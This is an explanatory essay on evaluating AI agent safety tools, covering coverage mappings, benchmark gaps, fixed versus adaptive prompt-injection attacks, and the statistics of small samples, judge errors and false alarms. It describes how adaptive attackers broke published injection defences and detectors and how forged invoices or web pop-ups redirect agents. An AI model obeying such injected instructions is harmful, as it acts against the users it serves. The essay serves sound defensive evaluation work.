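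A mapping of this kind can still show that somebody considered each heading and pointed to specific files, which a customer's engineers can open and check. It can also show what is missing. In this one, Microsoft writes that the toolkit has no tests for bias or fairness and doesn't yet evaluate whether its own measurements are effective.

A mapping can't show that a feature works against an attacker, that a customer has switched it on, or that the customer's organisation follows the framework, much of which concerns people and procedures. Microsoft states at the top that the document is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an audit, and tells organisations to do their own assessment with qualified auditors. Someone who copies "12 of 19, no gaps" onto a slide can easily leave out that disclaimer.

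### Why 9,500 passing tests are not 9,500 prevented risks

Software tests have a different purpose from safety benchmarks. A developer writes down an input and the output that the program should give, and the test passes if the program gives that output. For the rule "no payment above €5,000 without approval", tests might check that the engine allows €4,999, blocks €5,001, and still blocks €5,001 when the amount contains a comma. A test that checks whether the engine allows €4,900 would also pass, even though the engine would allow the forged €4,900 invoice from the earlier example.

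The number of tests depends partly on style, since one developer might write a single test with 50 inputs while another writes 50 tests. Many of the toolkit's tests may have nothing to do with attacks, because its packages also have to read configuration files, check signatures and keep logs. Developers normally fix failures before a release, so a perfect pass rate isn't surprising and can't be used to estimate how often the tool would stop an attack.

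The tests are useful for finding bugs. Microsoft lists them with its other engineering practices and doesn't claim that each one corresponds to a risk. But a reader who sees "all 10 risks" and "9,500 tests" in the same post may well assume that each test corresponds to one of those risks.

### Measuring what a test set misses

It's hard to measure how incomplete safety tests are because nobody has a full list of the ways an agent can do harm. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed SafeAudit, a method that generates new test cases and checks whether the lessons from an existing benchmark would have prevented the failures found in those cases.

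SafeAudit gives a language model a description of an agent's tools and asks it for sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, along with how each sequence could go wrong. For example, a search might return two people with the same name, and the agent might silently pick one. An account number might be out of date by the time the agent uses it, or the agent might not check whether its action took effect. The language model then turns each of these patterns into concrete cases, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent's judgement. The main experiment used 500 cases per environment (such as email or travel), with 20 for each of 25 patterns, and none of the cases needs an attacker.

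A new case may still be an old one in different words. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a short rule for each case in the existing benchmark, saying what the agent must or must not do. They reduced these to a compact set that makes the agent safe on the benchmark's own cases. Then they ran the new cases, adding the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removing each case that became safe. Whatever remained was "uncovered":

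uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after all the rules ÷ all generated cases

They applied the method to three benchmarks, with four environments and three models for each. Averaged over the environments, the uncovered rates were:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

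Chen and colleagues summarise this by saying that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. The data don't quite support that. The overall average is about 31%, but all 12 results for AgentHarm are below 20%. More importantly, the rate is a share of the cases SafeAudit generated, many of which may have been safe from the start. It is not a share of all unsafe patterns, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Chen and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they call the space of unsafe interactions unbounded and don't claim to cover all of it.

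The uncovered rate also depends on the model. The rules are instructions that no software enforces, so a case can remain unsafe because the benchmark had no relevant lesson or because the model failed to apply one. On five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5 had uncovered rates of 7 to 13%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B had 28 to 46%. The benchmark was the same for both models, so its gaps can't explain the difference. The choice of judge also affects the rate. When GPT-4.1 replaced the usual judge, the rate for GPT-4o-mini on email tasks fell from 56% to 46%.

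GPT-5, a 2025 model, performed best in the test. Its instructions summarized everything that could be learned from the benchmark, yet it still acted unsafely in about one in eleven of the generated cases. A policy engine that enforced the rules might have done better, but Chen and colleagues left that to future work.

### Wide coverage, shallow tests

As with a single benchmark, coverage of a whole field can be misleading. Li and colleagues conclude that counting the benchmarks for each risk overstates the depth of the testing. They sorted their 40 agent-safety benchmarks by ten categories of risk and counted how many made each risk a main target. Nine of the ten categories had at least three benchmarks. Multi-agent risks had nine, memory had seven, privacy and autonomy had six each, and tool misuse had five.

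All nine multi-agent benchmarks use sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give agents a fixed set of tools. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a chain of others in a realistic deployment. The six memory benchmarks all involve an attacker who plants or corrupts information. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker. The "environment" category should include damage to digital systems, but its benchmarks deal almost entirely with household robots.

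A toolmaker could therefore test a product on every available memory benchmark, do well on all of them, and still learn nothing about how the product handles forgotten instructions. The tenth category, robustness, has no benchmark of its own, although seven benchmarks touch on it. This category includes whether an agent that behaves safely continues to do so when the user rephrases a request.

The counts depend on judgement. One of the survey's authors assigned the categories, and language models only flagged possible mistakes, so another researcher might categorise a benchmark or two differently. The coverage labels don't strictly follow the counts either. Li and colleagues describe coverage of tool misuse as "high" and coverage of prompt injection as "moderate", though each has five benchmarks. These small differences don't affect the finding about depth, which is based on what the benchmarks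 have in common.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger review of all kinds of AI safety benchmarks. Of 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Another 33 search for new examples of a risk that researchers already understand, for instance by automatically varying the prompts. Five use known weaknesses of machine learning that safety tests usually ignore, and only two look for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues regard their exact counts as indicative, but misclassifying a few benchmarks would not change the overall pattern.

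### Naming the boundary

A toolmaker might call this standard unfair because no test can cover unknown risks. Yu and colleagues agree that nobody can list those risks, but they think researchers should search for them more than they do. SafeAudit shows that such a search can find failures an existing test set missed.

But testers should still report the omissions they know about. They know which attacks they tried, which languages they used and which tools the agent had, and they usually know of several risks they left out for lack of time or money. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark do so. Their example is a test of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. If its makers say they excluded manipulation over several turns of conversation, a company planning a chatbot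 knows what else to test.

A report can state briefly which risks it leaves out. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) assesses protections for a single coding agent against the same OWASP agentic list that Microsoft uses. Its table has one column showing whether each risk is in scope and another giving the reason. Insecure communication between agents is out of scope because there is only one agent. Rogue agents are out of scope because, according to the paper, they would have to operate undetected across a wider environment. Exploitation of people's trust in the agent is out of scope "due to methodological constraint". That reason is vague, but readers can still see that the paper did not test this risk.

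Such a table is more useful than ten green ticks to a company that runs several agents, even though it looks worse, because it shows that the messages between the agents need other protection. Readers can also dispute the table's reasons, for example by arguing that a single coding agent could go rogue on one machine.

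## Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Testers who list the risks they covered should also describe the attacker they used, because an attack success rate depends on both the tool and the attacker. A classifier may stop 95% of the attacks in a public collection but few of those from someone who has spent a week studying the classifier.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word the same forged payment instruction, and a classifier catches 990 of them. A fixed test, which uses attacks written beforehand, would include some of the 1,000 and give an attack success rate of about 1%. An attacker who keeps revising the wording needs only one of the ten that work, and will sooner or later find one. A low average success rate over a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will stop an attacker who adapts.

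### Twelve defences, tested again

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Three were instructions, three were forms of training, four were classifiers, and two relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. None was a policy engine. The attackers were automated search programs and more than 500 people in an online competition.

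Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Against two defences based on instructions, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. It exceeded 90% against three of the four classifiers and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Against MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check, it reached 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

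Nasr and colleagues show, for a wide range of defences, that an attack success rate near zero on a fixed test is poor evidence that a defence will resist a determined attacker. Their numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different benchmarks and several concern chatbots rather than agents. The numbers also don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the study assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it took. The researchers still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection, because these stop some unsophisticated attacks.

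Toolmakers often make the problem worse by building their defences around known attacks, for instance by training on them. A fixed test may then contain attacks very similar to the ones the tool was built to stop. According to Nasr and colleagues, a defence is often especially easy to defeat if the only evidence for it is an almost perfect score on a public benchmark.

### Smaller gaps

Later studies have found gaps of very different sizes between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven existing defences on agents built from two small open models. For each defence, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8%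 for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Some of that increase may not come from adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so He and colleagues used a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, the increase would look larger than it is. But six automated attacks are a fairly mild test, and a stronger attacker might have produced a larger increase.

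The same study has a cleaner example of how a fixed test can exaggerate an improvement. He and colleagues trained a model to resist injections, then trained a second version that also had to reason about whether each action served the user's task. On fixed attacks that neither version had seen in training, the reasoning cut attack success from 19.6% to 4.2%, a reduction of almost four-fifths. Against an adaptive attack, it cut success from 40.0% to 27.5%, a reduction of less than a third. A buyer who saw only the fixed-test result would expect far too much protection against attackers who adapt.

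Their finished defence did better, with average adaptive attack success of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. That is promising, but they tested it themselves, and many of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in their makers' papers.

A small gap between fixed and adaptive results doesn't necessarily mean that a tool is robust. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested 21 combinations of agent and defence against malicious pop-ups on web pages. One detector, SnapGuard, looked fairly strong on one type of agent, where fixed pop-ups succeeded 15.9% of the time, but the rate rose to 80.6% when the attacker could adapt. In 16 of the 21 combinations, though, the fixed pop-ups already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so adaptation could add little. Several of the same defences had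 kept attack success to nearly 0% on an older fixed set with more obvious attacks. A toolmaker could therefore have reported an excellent score by choosing the older of the two fixed sets.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The starting rates in that comparison are those for the fixed pop-ups, so the 0% also seems to come from a fixed test, with attacks much like those the detector was trained on.

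### A detector that blocked 94.53%

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a single tool performs as the attacker gets more attempts. The team, which is not the one behind SafeAudit, collected prompt injections, most of them from live websites, and built a detector to screen pages before a browsing agent reads them. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. The team then let an automated attacker revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

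| Attempts allowed | Attack success without detector | Attack success with detector | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

The toolmaker could truthfully advertise that the detector blocks 94.53% of injected pages, or that it cuts successful attacks by two-thirds, but against a patient attacker it prevents only about one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. When the detector blocked a page, the attacker tried another version. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 did so on a page the detector had let through.

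The detector still helped somewhat. The attacker needed an average of 17 attempts per task, up from 10, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. For attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just distort the agent's answer, success within 64 attempts fell from 82% to 67%. But the detector also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed on clean pages from 98% to 91%.

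A user might not notice these attacks. With the detector on, 194 attacks changed something, and the agent still finished the user's task in 182 of them, so the task completion rate would have been almost no help in detecting them.

Chen and colleagues ran the same attacker against seven agents without the detector, and the fixed test turned out to be a poor guide even to which agent was safest:

| Agent's model | Original injections | After up to 64 attempts |
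|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

Sonnet 5 did worse than Kimi K2 on the original injections, but adapted attacks succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5. All seven agents have low attack success rates in the first column, and somebody choosing between them on that basis could easily pick one of the most vulnerable.

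The study covers one detector, which its makers tested on one agent, so the 10% reduction may not hold for other products. The difference between the two columns is better supported, because it appears for all seven agents.

### Success over repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

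1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Under this formula, an attack success rate of 2% per attempt gives the attacker an 18% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 73% within 64 and 87% within 100. More attempts often take little extra effort. Someone who sends forged invoices to a company can send a hundred as easily as ten. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

The formula is only a rough guide, because attempts are often not independent. If an attacker learns from failures, later attempts are more likely to work, so the true chance of success is higher than the formula gives. The true chance is lower if some targets are harder than others. In the extreme case, an attack might always work on 2% of tasks and never on the other 98%. The average success rate is then 2% per attempt, but the chance of ever succeeding on a randomly chosen task is also 2%, however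 often the attacker tries. Resending the same text also doesn't help against a classifier that always gives it the same verdict.

Both effects appear in published results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, under adaptive attack in coding tasks. The table shows these figures, and those for the browsing agent with its detector, next to what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

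| Test | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent with detector | 1 | | 1.37% |
| | 8 | 10% | 60.35% |
| | 16 | 20% | 69.63% |
| | 64 | 59% | 84.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 1 | | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula's estimate is far too low for the browsing agent because the first attempt used the original injection and the revised versions were much more effective. The attacker's progress then slowed, presumably because the remaining tasks were harder to attack. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is about right at 10 attempts and far too high at 100, as one would expect if some tasks were nearly impossible for that attacker to break. Since the first number in each series was not enough to predict the rest, testers need to measure success at several numbers of attempts and report each result.

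### Two defences that held

Some defences still work when the attacker adapts. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which resembles a policy engine. A language model drafts rules for each task and can extend them as the agent works, while ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and every test was run three times. The researchers wrote a new attack tailored to Progent's design and compared it with one of AgentDojo's standard attacks.

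| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The attack success rate didn't rise, whereas it had climbed above 90% for most of the twelve earlier defences. A plausible reason is that clever wording doesn't work on ordinary software. Progent's developers had also tried adaptive attacks, with a stronger model, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

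The attack, however, may have been weak. It was a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues don't describe revising it after failures, so it was designed with the defence in mind but wasn't fully adaptive. They suspect that the wording meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it. Their three conditions didn't include the new attack on the undefended agent, which would have helped to settle this. If the attack had rarely worked there either, its failure against Progent would be little evidence that the defence was effective.

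They also didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as posting a customer list to a public Slack channel, as in Microsoft's example. Such attacks are probably the most serious threat to any policy engine. The protection also reduced task completion by two-fifths, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Although the researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on this approach, they are careful to say that their result is consistent with the idea that such defences are harder to beat but doesn't establish it.

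The other defence that held was an output filter, a short piece of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine configurations, one of which had no defence. The chatbot's instructions contained three secrets, including an access token. An automated attacker tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and learning from the replies.

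Five defences other than the filter looked respectable after 25 rounds, but in longer campaigns each reached a severity score of at least 0.9 out of 1, in effect a leak of all the secrets. The first failed at round 39 and the last at round 277. The last one had leaked only a fragment in its first 25 rounds. Both configurations with the output filter survived all 500 rounds, and in repeated runs Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks, as they describe them, would make 30,000, so the exact total is unclear.)

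The result was zero because the filter and the scorer used the same kind of text matching. Deep and colleagues counted a leak when a reply contained, word for word, a secret, the chatbot's name or a long enough phrase from its instructions. The filter should therefore have stopped any leak that the scorer could detect. A policy engine has the same problem when its own rules decide what counts as a violation. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would escape both the filter and the scorer. The result shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies of known text, even under long attack. This is valuable for something like a password, but it doesn't show that no information got out.

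The test also used a chatbot that answered one message at a time, not an agent that took actions. The paper gives no false positive rate for the filter. It also recommends Swept AI, which sells security testing and employs most of the paper's authors.

Defences that fail individually may still be worth combining. According to the paper's summary, every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but a configuration that combined all the defences except the output filter leaked something in only 23 of 5,000 attacks. The highest severity score among those leaks was 0.10. A single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the leaks contained one.

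These two studies make it reasonable to expect more from fixed rules in ordinary software than from a model's judgement, at least for harms that somebody can define exactly. They don't support a claim that such rules are unbreakable.

### Can a defence ever pass?

A toolmaker might object that adaptive testing has no natural end. A critic can ask for 1,000 attempts after the tool survives 64, or for human experts after it survives an attack program. No defence could then count as good, so the toolmaker might as well report the fixed test, which at least has a definite result that others can repeat.

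The objection is partly right. Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail. But most protection has this limitation, and people can still compare products. Manufacturers sell safes with ratings for how many minutes they resist a given set of tools. Buyers understand that no safe will resist forever, and they use the rating to compare a 15-minute safe with a 30-minute one.

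A safety tool's result can be just as definite if the testers state what the attacker knew, how much effort went into the attack and how many attempts the attacker had. Each of these can change the result considerably. Attack success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew its design. As for effort, on a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time. Against the BrowseSafe++ detector, allowing 64 attempts instead of 8 raised the attack success rate from 60% to 84%.

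Zhang and colleagues give a good example of such a statement. Their attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but can't see the model's weights. It can change the pop-up and the look of the pages it controls, but not the user's task or the defence. It gets at most ten rounds against the defended agent for each page. Readers can object that ten rounds are too few, and another team can repeat the test with fifty.

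The count of an attacker's attempts should include practice on other agents. Zhang and colleagues optimised pop-ups against one agent, then used them unchanged on agents built from two other models. The average success rate across the defences was between 84% and 95%. A company that locks out visitors after three failures would gain little protection against an attacker who had practised on a similar agent.

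Describing the attacker used in a test also protects toolmakers from unfair conclusions. In BrowseSafe++, the automated attacker used a detailed review of each failed run to plan the next attempt. A criminal who emails forged invoices to a company may never learn why the agent ignored them, and may have to wait days to see whether any worked. For that company, 84% could be much too pessimistic. Tests with adaptive attackers also don't always produce bad results. Attacks that had to change something succeeded within 64 attempts 7.90% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91.41% of the time against Kimi K2. The test clearly separated a stronger agent from a weaker one, though 7.90% is still too high to give an agent unsupervised access to a bank account.

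Fixed tests remain useful alongside adaptive ones. They take few resources to run, and a developer can repeat the same attacks after every update to see whether something has broken. They also give some indication of how an agent would handle attackers who post one injection on a website and hope that some agent obeys it. Many of the injections that Chen and colleagues collected were of this kind. Even for this purpose, the attacks need to be replaced regularly. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections from live websites by type, position on the page and goal, and had seen 481 different combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026.

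## Small samples, zero results and rare attacks

Any safety test uses a limited number of cases, so its result depends partly on which cases the testers chose. The violation rates published for Microsoft's toolkit, 26.67% with prompt instructions and 0.00% with the policy engine, look precise to a hundredth of a percentage point, but the test had only 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts.

### A percentage without its count

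Judging by Microsoft's wording, the 26.67% is probably 12 of 45, but 4 of 15 and 16 of 60 give the same percentage. Readers who see only the percentage can't tell which count it came from, and people repeat percentages more readily than counts. For example, the maxrave.dev post *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* repeats the rate from the project's front page and calls the comparison a bold claim.

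With 45 prompts, each violation adds 2.2 percentage points to the rate. The test couldn't have produced a rate between 0% and 2.2%, so the decimals in "0.00%" add no information.

The count also determines how far the observed rate may be from the underlying rate, the one the testers would find if they could try every prompt of the same kind. Wilson's formula gives a range for it. If *x* of *n* cases are violations and *r* = *x*/*n*, the two ends of the range are

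[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the underlying rate. For 12 of 45, the middle of the interval is 28.5% and the margin is 12.5 points either way.

| Count behind "26.67%" | 95% interval |
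|---|---|
| 4 of 15 | 11% to 52% |
| 12 of 45 | 16% to 41% |
| 16 of 60 | 17% to 39% |

Even on the most likely reading, the instructions could be failing on one adversarial prompt in six or on two in five.

### Zero out of 45

The simplest textbook confidence interval, *r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), fails when a test finds no violations. It becomes 0% ± 0%, which implies there is no uncertainty even if the test used only 45 prompts.

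A better approach is to find how high the underlying rate could be before a perfect score becomes hard to believe. If the agent breaks a rule with probability *p* on each prompt, it gets through 45 prompts without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)^45. With an underlying rate of 2%, that happens 40% of the time, so a perfect score would be unremarkable. With 5%, it happens 10% of the time. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance:

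(1 − *p*)^45 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 6.4%

This is a one-sided 95% limit. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 7.9%. With either method, 0 of 45 is compatible with violations on one in sixteen adversarial prompts.

The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

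| Cases, no failures | Upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The row for 15 cases applies to the valid prompts. Even if the toolkit wrongly blocked none of them, it could still block nearly one in five legitimate requests in general. The test is therefore much too small to show that the toolkit does not interfere with ordinary work.

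The test is large enough to show that the two rates differ. Suppose the testers gave both versions of the agent the same 45 adversarial prompts and the engine made no difference. Each of the 12 violations would then have been equally likely to occur in either version, and all 12 would have occurred in the version without the engine in only one of 4,096 tests (0.5¹²). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but scoring by the engine's own rules may explain it. Small tests can often detect a big difference but give only a rough estimate of its size.

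### Which prompts the 45 stand for

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent random draws from the population that matters, such as all the attacks an agent will meet in a year of use. Prompts that people write by hand don't fit this assumption, because testers write the attacks that occur to them and nobody has a list of all future attacks to sample from.

The 45 hand-written prompts are also grouped, with four or five for each of Microsoft's ten risk categories. If an engine that stops one attack in a category usually stops the others too, these prompts provide less evidence than 45 unrelated ones would. In the extreme case, where all the prompts in a category always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper limit for zero violations rises from 6.4% to 26%. The appropriate limit is presumably between the two, but the published rates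 don't help to locate it. The 6.4% is best read as the minimum uncertainty to allow for.

A policy engine gives the same verdict on the same action every time, so its violation rate of zero on a fixed list of proposed actions has no sampling error. This is the strongest argument that such an engine needs no statistics, but it applies only to the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, performance on the wider population of questions that the test is supposed to represent. For the actions that an agent will propose next month, the error may be large, so a buyer can be wrong to expect zero violations even when the toolmaker's result for the list is correct.

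NIST says that ordinary benchmark practice often mixes up different measures of performance or fails to quantify uncertainty adequately, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and similarly found that 198 acknowledge uncertainty in some form, but typically in a disclaimer, and that confidence intervals are rare. Readers can't tell from a disclaimer that results "may vary" whether they may vary by one percentage point or by twenty.

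### Repeated runs and the best run

Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, so a single run per prompt can miss a failure that happens one time in five. Running each prompt several times helps, but ten runs of 45 prompts aren't worth 450 separate prompts. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective cases = *mk* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

for *m* prompts with *k* runs each. Here ρ measures how strongly runs of the same prompt agree, from 0 (no more than runs of different prompts) to 1 (always the same result). Suppose all 450 runs are free of violations:

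| Agreement between runs (ρ) | Effective cases | Upper limit for zero violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 82 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 45 | 6.4% |

The bottom row is correct if the agent proposes the same action every time it gets a given prompt and the engine gives that action the same verdict, because the nine extra runs per prompt then add no information. A headline of "0 violations in 450 runs" would lead readers to use the top row instead.

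The models that Keller and colleagues recommend deal with this by estimating how much of the variation in results comes from each source and how difficult each question is. If most of the variation is between prompts, testers should write more prompts, while extra runs are worthwhile if most of it is between runs of the same prompt.

A toolmaker who runs a test several times may also be tempted to report only the best run. Suppose a tool lets through 5% of attacks at random. It has about a 10% chance of stopping all 45 attacks in a test. If the test is run ten times, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 65%, and the toolmaker can truthfully report that run as "0 of 45" violations. All ten runs together would probably show about 22 violations in 450 attempts, or 5%.

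This can happen without any intent to deceive. A team may run the test, find three violations, adjust a setting, run it again, and stop when the count reaches zero. Some of the adjustments were probably real improvements, but the team also stopped when chance was most likely to have lowered the count. The final score then makes the system look safer than it is, and the confidence interval around it will be too low, because the formula assumes that nobody chose the run for its result. One more run on new attacks, with the settings frozen, would remove the problem.

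### Judges that make mistakes

Somebody or something has to decide whether each run was a violation. If a language model does this, its errors change the rate:

observed rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of clean runs wrongly flagged

A judge that is accurate enough to evaluate an agent with frequent violations may be useless when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 96% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of clean runs. If the true violation rate is 30%, the measured rate is 31.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 4.9%, and four in five of the flagged runs are clean.

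A judge can also miss violations, which makes the tool look safer than it is. If a judge misses a fifth of violations but never flags a clean run, a score of 0 of 45 is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 8%, compared with 6.4% for a judge that makes no errors. Testing 45,000 prompts would make the confidence interval very narrow, but it would still be centred on the wrong number, because a larger sample doesn't correct for false alarms or missed violations.

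If the testers know both error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate. But when violations are rare, a small mistake in the error rates can change the answer a lot. In the example with a true rate of 1%, if the judge wrongly flagged 4% of clean runs but the testers believed it flagged 3%, they would calculate a true rate of 2.1%.

Testers usually estimate an automated judge's errors by comparing it with people on a small sample, so the estimate is imprecise. Yu and colleagues did this for a test they built of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. Their judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items (presumably 23), which gives a 95% interval of 59% to 88%. They report that the disagreements arose mainly when the expert inferred a meaning that the text didn't state. Such errors are likely to affect some kinds of conversation much more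 than others, so they may not cancel out even in a comparison between two models.

A benchmark can validate its judge and still not report the uncertainty that comes from its sample. AIR 2024 tests whether models refuse requests that regulations or company policies prohibit. Its judge's agreement with people was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yu and colleagues credit the benchmark for checking this, but point out that it reports refusal rates without confidence intervals.

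### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 100 of which result from attacks. A classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions, and both rates are exactly right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

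Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. An employee who checks them all will look at about 105 harmless actions for every attack, and may well stop paying attention before the next attack.

A test with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate actions hides this completely. With 1,000 of each, the same classifier flags 950 attacks and 10 legitimate actions. It classifies 97% of the cases correctly, and 99% of its alarms are real. Nothing about the classifier differs between the two settings. In general,

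share of alarms that are real = *ad* ÷ (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

where *a* is the share of actions that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate.

| Attacks among all actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Reporting accuracy at realistic frequencies wouldn't solve the problem. On the million actions, the classifier is right 99.0% of the time, but a program that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, because it is wrong only about the 100 attacks. A missed attack and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so when attacks are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the number of false alarms.

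The classifier may still be worth having. About one in 198,000 of the actions it doesn't flag is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions, so attacks are about twenty times rarer among the unflagged actions. Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If the action goes to a slower, more accurate check that costs a fraction of a cent, the false alarms are a minor expense. If a payment is held until a manager can review it, the company will probably switch the classifier off.

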